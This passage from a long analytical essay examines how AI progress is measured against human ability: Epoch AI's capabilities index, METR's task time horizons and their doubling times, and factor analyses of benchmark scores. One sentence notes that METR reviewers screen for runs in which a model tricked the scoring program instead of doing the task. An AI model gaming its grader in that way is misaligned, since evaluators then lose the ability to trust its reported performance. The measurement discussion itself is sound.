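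The assumed slope is realistic for at least one hard test. In Epoch AI's data, one setting of GPT-5 nano has an index value of 138.81 and scores 8% on FrontierMath, while one setting of GPT-5 mini has an index value of 141.96 and scores 19%. Solving the formula for the scale with these two results gives about 3.2 points. Two models are far too few to fit a curve properly, but this is roughly in line with the assumed value.

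If weak human test-takers score 30% on the assumed benchmark and strong ones 70%, the human range is only 5.1 points wide and models cross it in four months. Suppose also that test makers keep producing benchmarks, each 13 points harder than the last. Scores on each one would stay near zero for a while, rise steeply within a year and level off near the maximum just as scores on the next began to rise. News reports would describe models suddenly beating one benchmark after another, while the index rose in a straight line throughout.

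So a fast crossing on one exam is poor evidence that progress has sped up. Likewise, a steady rise in the index is poor evidence that models pass people slowly on any given exam. Using the index against the fast-crossing argument requires showing where people score on it.

### Adding people

In 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab put people and models on one scale. It treated groups of people as extra test-takers, in nine tiers from the average human to committees of domain experts, and fitted them jointly with the models.

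Giving each human tier its own value of *C* did not work, because no single number can put people above models on one test and below them on another. Most people get nearly everything right on visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1 and do little better than guessing on GPQA, while many models do the reverse. Each test-taker therefore has four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the weighted sum replaces *C* in the logistic curve. The curve starts at the score a guesser would get, which is 25% on a four-option exam. Because the abilities add up, strength in one can make up for weakness in another.

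This version predicts left-out scores far better than a single index does. The researchers named each of the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. The table gives their main results, from the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models against people | Projected crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous chemistry and biology | above every tier | already past |
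| Agentic capabilities (working through long tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index | about level with a skilled generalist | committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 | probably above the average person, below the experts | domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Legacy question answering | older, mostly saturated tests | below people | none |

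The last row means little, because nobody has run the current frontier models on the old tests that define it. The top row can also mislead. Every model since 2023 is above the human baselines on this axis, but the researchers attribute this to breadth of recall, not skill at doing science. On a test of hazardous chemistry, for example, domain experts scored 43% and the best model 81%. The skilled generalists' 22% on GPQA Diamond, which is below what guessing would be expected to give, is partly due to how its makers chose the questions.

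The bigger problem is that only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Many arrangements of abilities and weights therefore fit equally well, and the first runs of the program produced two different sets of axes. To get one answer, the researchers had to add assumptions. They required an expert to be at least as good as a generalist, and a committee at least as good as its members, on all four abilities. They also nudged each new release in a model family above the one before, by more when more time had passed between them.

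The requirement about experts seems mostly harmless, although people's occupations did not predict how well they did on ARC-AGI-2. The assumption that models improve with time is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to cite this work as evidence of steady progress, because it partly determines the position of recent models that have few scores. Epoch AI's own index does not use this assumption.

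Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs place the human tiers differently, and they fit the scores just as well as the other six. These four put the tiers much lower on the agentic axis, so models would soon be past all of them. They put the tiers higher on fluid intelligence, where the best models are still below the average human. Whether AI has overtaken an ordinary person at abstract puzzles therefore depends on which runs one believes. The six-to-four split isn't a 60% probability, because it can depend on where each run started.

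More human scores would help most, above all on long tasks, where the tiers rest on a handful of measurements.

### What "years in the human range" can mean

If a model's general level is an average of separate skills, it can look human without matching people at anything.

Suppose two skills, recall and puzzles, are each measured in points from the middle of the human range, which runs from −5 to +5 on both. A model that gains 15 points a year on both skills crosses each range in eight months. But suppose its recall is 60 points ahead of its puzzle-solving, because text contains many facts and few puzzles about coloured grids. When recall is at +30 and puzzles at −30, the average is 0, the level of a typical person, even though the model is far above the human range on recall and far below it on puzzles.

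In this example, the model's recall enters the human range four years and eight months before its puzzle skill leaves it. For three years and four months in the middle of that period, the model is better than everyone at recall and worse than everyone at puzzles. A single skill crosses the range in *W*/*v* years, where *W* is the width of the range and *v* is the yearly gain. With a gap *G* between the two skills, the whole passage takes (*W* + *G*)/*v* years. Here *G* is six times *W*, so the gap accounts for most of the time.

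In the Policy Lab's results, models were above the human baselines on scientific knowledge from 2023, but they are projected to pass the top performers on fluid intelligence only in mid-2028, more than five years later. On the same projection, models take around two years to go from average person to top performer on fluid intelligence, and about one year to go from skilled generalist to committee of experts on the agentic axis. These are extrapolations with wide margins, and the minority runs would change them. If they are even roughly right, much of the time models looked "roughly human" came from unevenness between skills, and only part came from the width of the human range.

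A long passage caused by *G* doesn't contradict Yudkowsky's claim that people differ little from one another. Defenders of fast crossing could add that once the weakest skills catch up, the machine will be at least as good as people at everything and far better at much of it, and that this could happen within a year or two of those skills first becoming comparable to a person's.

But the fast-crossing argument was about a general thinker, and a thinker that can't do some of what the job needs has not yet passed its human rivals. In the meantime its strengths are useful, and people have years to work with them and study them, which is most of what the slow-progress reply needs. However, the fact that models looked human for years doesn't show that the human range is wide, so that part of the reply fails.

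### Whether the scale has real units

The discussion so far has treated an index point as a fixed amount of capability. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, denies that anyone can know this.

Lewis's complaint concerns interval scales, on which a step of one unit always means the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature. Exam marks are not an interval scale for mathematical ability, since the step from 3 to 4 out of 10 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. Lewis thinks AI capability is more like skill at football than speed at sprinting. A sprinter twice as good as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds, but it is hard to say what a footballer twice as good as Zidane would be like.

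The logistic curve determines how many index points a gain on a test is worth. With the scale of 3 points used above, going from 50% to 60% is worth 1.2 points and going from 89% to 99% is worth 7.5. If the curve were a straight line between 0% and 100%, the two gains would be worth the same. Ho and colleagues tried both shapes and the fits were almost identical, with the logistic curve explaining 86.4% of the variation and the straight line 86.8%, so we can't tell from the data which shape is right.

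A change of scale takes the objection further. Suppose we replace each capability *C* with *A* = 2^(*C*/5), and each difficulty *D* with *B* = 2^(*D*/5). Then *C* − *D* equals 5 log₂(*A*/*B*), so a formula written with *A* and *B* predicts exactly the same scores. But where *C* gains a steady 15 points a year, *A* doubles every four months, so the same test results show linear growth on one scale and exponential growth on the other.

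The choice of 5 is based on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. Lewis therefore regards the gradual chart of the index and the steep chart of time horizons as showing the same progress on different vertical axes. Neither axis is obviously right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5, whereas on the index it is a gain of five points.

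Lewis has the same suspicion about the bend in 2024. Test makers write benchmarks that separate the models of their day, and from 2024 they wrote many new ones in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. By his count, these benchmarks separate models about one and a half times as sharply as the older ones. Adding them makes the single scale depend more on what the new models do well, which could explain part of the apparent acceleration. Epoch AI found the same bend in time horizons and in a set of mathematics tests, but not in WeirdML, a single benchmark that the new tests could not affect. Lewis calls his own case far from conclusive, since the tests may really have become sharper and the fit may have allowed for it correctly. The lack of a bend in one test is also weak evidence for his case. Progress probably did speed up around 2024, but the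 factor of two is not a reliable estimate.

Lewis accepts more of the scale than his title suggests. Any stretching of the scale preserves the order of the models and a rough ordering of large gaps, just as people can agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Lewis also finds that replacing index values with ranks hardly changes the chart, with a correlation of about 0.97.

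Stretching the scale also leaves calendar time unchanged, which is what the fast-crossing argument is about. If models pass a weak group of testers in one year and a strong group three years later, stretching the scale moves the models and the people together and doesn't change either date. So his objection doesn't affect the crossing times on single tests, or the finding that models overtook people on different skills in different years. It does undermine the claim that progress through the range was steady, and any forecast that extends a straight line, including the Policy Lab's projected dates for 2027 and 2028.

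It also applies to Yudkowsky's unitless line from mouse to Einstein. He can still say that the gap between chimp and human is larger than the gap between two humans, because that only requires ranking large gaps by size. But the drawing doesn't show how many times larger it is, and a forecast of speed would need that ratio.

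## How long a task AI can complete

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, measures the length of the tasks AI models can complete by how long those tasks take skilled humans. This gives a scale in minutes and hours, whereas Yudkowsky's line has no units and Epoch AI's index has arbitrary ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, called the time horizon. The paper's chart of time horizons against model release dates has become one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

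### From tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a computer program can grade. The original suite had 170: 97 from HCAST, 7 eight-hour machine-learning research projects from RE-Bench, and 66 pieces of programming work that take a person 30 seconds or less. Picking which of four file names belongs to a shell script, one of the shortest tasks, takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a trading-strategy tester thirtyfold takes eight hours.

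To find these lengths, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average and generally get the same instructions as the models. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (the *n*th root of the product of *n* times), because one very slow attempt distorts it less than an ordinary average. It leaves out failed attempts, since people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. Only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Where METR has no usable time, its researchers estimate one, as they did for 21 of the original tasks.

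Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, in a set-up that lets it run commands and read the results. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work. Every run ends as a pass or a fail. METR then fits this curve to each model's results separately:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and the fit finds the values of *h* and *β* that best match the passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are closely related, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of sixteen tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

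Rearranging the curve gives the horizon at any other success rate *p*:

horizon at *p* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On the original suite, METR measured its horizon as 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. For *p* = 0.8 the bracket is 1/4, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/*β*). Taking logarithms gives 1/*β* = ln(289/27) ÷ ln 4 = 1.71, so *β* is about 0.58. Its successor, Opus 4.6, has almost the same slope, based on horizons of about 719 and 70 minutes derived from METR's March 2026 analysis.

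A slope of 0.58 is shallow, so Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and still has a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. A shallow slope also means that a fairly small gain in success rate is enough to double the horizon. A model with the same slope and a horizon of 578 minutes would succeed at a 289-minute task 60% of the time, compared with 50% for Opus 4.5.

Taken literally, the curve also gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of about six seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. In a list of the measure's limits that METR published, one of the paper's lead authors estimates that measuring them would take about 300 very different tasks at every length, with far fewer than 1% of the tasks marked wrongly.

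A model can have a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length while consistently passing some and failing others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which is around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### The series from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

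In January 2026, METR moved to a larger suite of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). Most of the values in the table come from this suite. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, has a value only on the original suite.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
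| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

A correction separates the last two rows from the others. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program also penalised large values of *β*, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, whose 50% point lies near the longest tasks in the suite, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake made the newest horizons too long. Fixing it shortened them by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's horizon fell from 320 minutes to 293, and older models' horizons changed less.

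The suite also has too few hard tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it passes to estimate its horizon, but only 31 of the 228 take eight hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks above eight hours at least some of the time, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR staff member. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the figure for Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, is only a lower bound.

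Near this ceiling the answer depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the model. METR's analysis of March 2026 recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon in several defensible ways:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's published fit | 11 h 59 min |
| the same fit, pretending it passed every task under 15 minutes | about 9 h |
| correcting for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
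| leaving out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| leaving out public tasks and correcting the lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the model does better in the second row, yet its horizon shrinks. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the horizon is shorter. The public tasks made a difference mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on RE-Bench, which is entirely public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

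The newest measurements are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November. The update adds tasks that are more open-ended and would take people far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they agree with the older series. A horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 that doubled every four months would have reached 40 hours by early September, when OpenAI released Astra.

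### Four doubling times

People quote very different growth rates for the horizon, and each comes from a different stretch of the data.

The original seven-month doubling time comes from Kwa and colleagues, who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date for frontier models from 2019 to early 2025. They found that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. When METR moved to the new task suite, it re-tested only 14 of its 33 models. It kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and the combined series gave a doubling time of 196 days.

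On METR's new task suite, the time horizon of models released since 2023 doubles every 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period. For models released since 2024, the doubling time is 89 days on the new suite and 109 on the old one. METR gives no interval for the 89-day estimate, which is based on the fewest models. Part of the apparent speed-up therefore comes from looking at later years, and part comes from the new tasks, which lowered GPT-4's estimated horizon by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, because it had no strict rule for choosing them.

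The fourth figure, a doubling time of "about four months", is now the most common in the press. Newsroom America attributes it to METR's original plot, but it is much closer to the 131 days from the later fit. Between the end points, task length rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6 in 35 months. That is a factor of 205, or about 7.7 doublings, which gives a similar doubling time of 4.6 months. This estimate is approximate because GPT-4's value predates the March 2026 correction.

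The growth rate is much more certain than any single horizon. The interval for Opus 4.6's horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. Over those 35 months, the doubling time would be about 5.5 months at the bottom of that interval and 3.5 months at the top, a factor of about 1.5. The doubling time varies much less because the series covers so many doublings.

Even people close to the data have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes its author's forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. After that result, the paper considers it no longer very plausible that agents will still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December. If the estimate of a working week for Astra is right, the horizon reached the top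 of the forecast's range months before the end of 2026.

### Extending the line to a month and a year

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, and a working year is about 2,000. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so a month is log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings away and a year is 7.4. If the horizon doubles every four months, it will reach a month in about 15 months and a year in about 30. The other growth rates give quite different dates.

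| Doubling time | Data behind it | Growth per year | 167 hours | 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025, both suites | 3.6 times | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 131 days | since 2023, new suite | 7 times | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 4 months | rounded recent estimate | 8 times | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 89 days | since 2024, new suite | 17 times | January 2027 | November 2027 |

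Kwa and colleagues had estimated that AI would reach the one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At the recent growth rates, it would do so a year or more earlier.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time, but there are reasons to expect it to lengthen or shorten. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January update, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' spending on computing and can no longer grow so fast. But according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in autumn 2026 and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI assistance. If horizons have kept following benchmark scores, Anthropic's doubling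 time would have roughly halved.

The lead author's list of limits also includes an argument from principle. An AI that could do anything a person can would have no longest task, so its horizon would be infinite. Steady exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. There is little data on when that would happen. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI timelines, changing the one parameter that controls this effect can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

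Extending the line also assumes that year-long tasks differ from hour-long ones only in length. The longest tasks in the suite behind these trends take 30 hours, so a working month is more than five times as long as any of them, and a working year is nearly seventy times as long. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. But most projects that take a person months involve colleagues, managers and changing plans, and METR's suite has no tasks in which the model works with a person. The lead author can't say whether a model with a three-year horizon could do three years of work alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.

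### Clean tasks and messy work

A suite of automatically scored tasks leaves out much of what people do at work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls many of the tasks contrived and draws on METR's own list of how they differ from real jobs. Automatic scoring leaves little room for judgement about what makes a good solution. None of the tasks involves other people or other AI agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalize mistakes severely.

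METR accepts all this but argues that it affects how long the horizon is more than how fast it grows. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or an environment that changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on messy and clean ones. On SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real software projects, the horizon doubled even faster, about every 70 days.

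These checks only partly support METR's answer, because they cover models up to early 2025 and a program scored even the messiest tasks. When METR later graded models' work as a whole instead of with automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. The lead author says this gap is hard to close because developers can use any task that a program can score for reinforcement learning, so models get the most training on the kind of task METR is able to set.

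The sharpest recent criticism uses records from AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons people infer from Epoch AI's index are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure.

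Much of this difference was predictable. When METR tried its method on a small set of its own software fixes, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. Company researchers know their own projects, so a task that takes them 16 minutes might take METR's contractors one to five hours. After allowing for this, a gap of roughly two to eight times remains, which messiness could explain.

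Naam also reports that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Familiarity with the code can't explain this, because a constant difference between newcomers and experts would leave the growth rate unchanged. A few months of data from one company are too little to overturn a trend of several years, but they count against METR's claim that the trend holds in messier work.

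### Who sets the clock

METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete are only as accurate as its figures for how long people take, and it has few measured times for the long tasks that now matter most. In the original suite, METR had timed people on 148 of 169 tasks. In the new one, it has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers estimated the rest. Witkin adds that the people METR timed are a very small sample drawn from its own circle, and METR says that most of them went to one of the world's top 100 universities.

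Unusually skilled testers would finish tasks faster, which would make the tasks look shorter and lower the horizon. But METR's testers don't know the projects, which makes tasks look longer. On balance, METR thinks its times are probably too long for a professional doing equivalent work, and it suggests reading a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours.

METR argues that the small number of human completion times has little effect on the doubling time. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so random errors of two or three times in individual tasks hardly change it, and METR's simulations support this. But the analysis of March 2026 shows that such errors inflate the horizons of the newest models in particular. It estimates that 80% of single human attempts come within three times of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses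 within four times. The tasks labelled as the longest are more likely than others to have overestimated lengths, just as the highest mark in an exam probably involved some luck. Correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25 to 40%, with very wide uncertainty.

Tom Cunningham, a colleague of the lead author, raised a related worry that the chart will misstate how much progress sped up in 2025 if METR's researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate how long the longer tasks take. Random error mostly averages out across models, but a consistent error in the long tasks affects only the models strong enough to attempt them. The faster doubling times depend on those models, so those times are less certain than the seven-month figure.

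### Whether the method produces the trend

METR's curve uses the logarithm of task length, and its best-known chart has a logarithmic vertical axis. A reader could reasonably suspect that these choices would turn any kind of progress into a straight line.

METR estimates each model's horizon separately and without using its release date, so the fitting method doesn't force the horizons onto an exponential curve. For models up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line on an ordinary axis or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. It rejected an S-shaped curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the early part of such a curve produce very different ceilings.

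Measuring the horizon in minutes raises a harder problem, which Lewis pointed out about the index. When the horizon of a model like Opus 4.5 doubles, its success rate on tasks at the old horizon rises by only ten percentage points, and no test result can show whether completing a two-day task is twice the achievement of completing a one-day task.

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, admires the care that went into the tasks but rejects human time altogether as a measure of difficulty. One task, a program to match payments across currencies and time zones, took people an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. It is long work for a person, but it may be hard for a model for other reasons, or not hard at all.

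Across METR's original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success. Yet METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy for what models find difficult. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, though price should roughly reflect hours. The lead author says he still doesn't know why. Marcus's objection therefore casts some doubt on any particular time horizon, but less on the trend across METR's own tasks.

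METR's choice of tasks is another possible source of bias, as it is for most test makers. It mainly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within one or two years. If its researchers tend to choose the kinds of long tasks they expect models to learn soon, the horizon will rise faster than it would on a random sample of long tasks. METR tries to make the tasks equally fair to people and models, but the lead author admits that selection bias remains possible.

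### What a long horizon lets people hand over

A time horizon describes how hard a task is. METR rejects the common reading that a 12-hour horizon means a model can work alone for 12 hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half the time on 12-hour tasks, and some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, especially where mistakes are serious and hard to spot. So people can't hand over every task shorter than 12 hours. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that people can automate. A stronger model may need help half as often, but its failures are likely to be more complicated and take a person longer to sort out. METR's task suite doesn't record how much time researchers spend on instructions, waiting and checking, which METR would need to know to estimate how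 much faster they work with a model.

### Horizons outside software

The software trend doesn't represent ability in general, because the same model has very different horizons on different kinds of work. METR applied its method to other fields and found exponential growth there too. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but on computer tasks that depend on seeing the screen they were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models perceived images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two hours on the original software suite but about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

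A gap of 40 to 100 times is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If screen-based work improved at the same rate as software, it would be about two years behind with a doubling every four months, and three to four years behind with a doubling every seven months. The coffee gap, a factor of about 60, would put that skill two years behind at the faster rate. Equal growth is a shaky assumption, particularly for physical work, but the result resembles the gaps between skills in the Policy Lab's projections.

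The November 2026 update included work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When models produce no useful results at a skill, METR has no time horizon to extrapolate, so nobody can say how far that skill lags behind software work.

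### How the series bears on a fast crossing

METR's chart has no line for human performance, so it doesn't show when models entered or left the human range. All of METR's testers are skilled, so the chart has no reference point for a weak thinker. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a professional two hours, and a slow adult might never finish them.

The closest thing to a human range in METR's data is the gap between contractors and maintainers. If contractors need 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a model with a one-hour horizon measured by contractors' times has a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes measured by maintainers' times. Its horizon must double another 2.3 to 4.2 times to reach an hour by the maintainers' measure. This takes 9 to 17 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and one and a half to two and a half years if it doubles every seven. The gap between these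 groups is mostly familiarity with a project and is much smaller than the gap between a simpleton and Einstein, but models would still take about a year or more to cross it.

The series is strong evidence against the fastest forecasts, at least while people still direct the research. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a working year within four weeks would take a doubling about every four days, which is more than twenty times as fast as the fastest trend METR has measured. The largest step in the recent series, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, was 1.3 doublings.

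This is much weaker evidence against the loose version of the fast view, in which the crossing takes anywhere from hours to a few years. If the four-month doubling holds, models would go from tasks of a day and a half to tasks of a year in about two and a half years, and most of that growth in absolute hours would come in the last year. Someone who judged progress by the length of projects AI can take on would see little change for a long time and then a great deal within months. Success rates on tasks of a fixed length would rise steadily throughout and give more warning.

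## Whether separate skills rise together

The reply based on language models relies on skills improving together, even though a single model can be far better at software than at physical work. Psychologists have studied how closely people's skills go together for over a century, and researchers now apply their methods to language models. Scores on different tests rise together, but the reason is much harder to establish, and how much broad progress proves depends on it.

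### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The correlation between two tests, a number from −1 to 1, measures how closely people's scores on one follow their scores on the other. Correlations between mental tests are almost all positive. To explain them, Spearman proposed a general factor, *g*, a single underlying dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

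Researchers often look for such a dimension with principal component analysis. They first rescale every test so that its scores have the same average and the same spread. The method then finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. If *K* tests all correlate with one another at the same positive level *r*, the first component's share of the variation is

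(1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*.

Ten unrelated tests therefore give a share of 10%, and ten tests that each correlate with the others at 0.5 give 55%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the typical share for people at 40 to 60%.

Psychologists still disagree about what a large first component means. Spearman attributed it to a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor would also appear if each test drew on a sample of many small, separate abilities, because any two tests would then share some abilities. A general factor in the scores therefore doesn't prove that people have a general ability.

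### Epoch AI's components and correlations

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this method to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. The analysis covers benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. The twelve largest weights ranged only from 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so science questions, programming and common-sense puzzles all counted to a similar degree. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI estimated each one from the five most similar models. This may make the scores look more closely related than they are, because it assumes that models that are alike on some tests are alike on others.

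To check whether the smaller components were meaningful, Epoch AI used parallel analysis, which compares them with the components of random data of the same shape. Only the second component came close to passing. It has positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights on tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

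Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two benchmarks order the same models. The median correlation across 15 benchmarks was 0.73. Staff sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. According to Epoch AI's short version of the analysis, the median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test thus predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test. Individual correlations are rough, though, because some pairs of benchmarks may have as few as five models in common, and with five models and no ties, a rank correlation can only change in steps of 0.1.

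### Why studies count different numbers of factors

Other researchers have found between one and eight dimensions. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used 591 models and 12 tests. According to Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ilić and Gignac expected to find the divisions psychologists use for people, such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and quantitative knowledge, but no such arrangement fitted the scores acceptably. The arrangement that did fit had a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variation, and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "achievement" because it looked more like learned knowledge than fluid reasoning.

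Burnell and colleagues (2023) studied only 29 models and found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size. Their statistical model did not meet the usual standard of fit, which they attributed to the small sample. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) again finds a single factor, which explains 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors across 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

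Part of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding how many components to keep. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps any component that captures more variation than one average test. Even random data can meet this threshold. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) calculated that in a table of random numbers for 96 models and 12 tests, the second component can capture as much variation as 1.57 average tests. Parallel analysis is stricter because it keeps only components that capture more variation than random data would produce, so it tends to keep fewer.

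The choice of tests also limits what researchers can find. *AGC-Bench* (2026) scores 83 models in six areas of creative work and reports a creativity factor that accounts for 81.5% of the variation. The factor remains after the researchers control for fluid reasoning. Mathematics and coding tests alone could not have revealed it. But controlling for fluid reasoning doesn't remove the effect of everything else that improved over the same period, so the result doesn't prove that creativity is a separate ability.

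Kearns shows that even the scale of the scores matters. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning tasks and found that one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks share. After he converted the scores to a logistic scale and adjusted for guessing, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Kearns attributes the dominant factor to model size, but this split appeared before he included size in the analysis, so the change of scale seems to have produced it.

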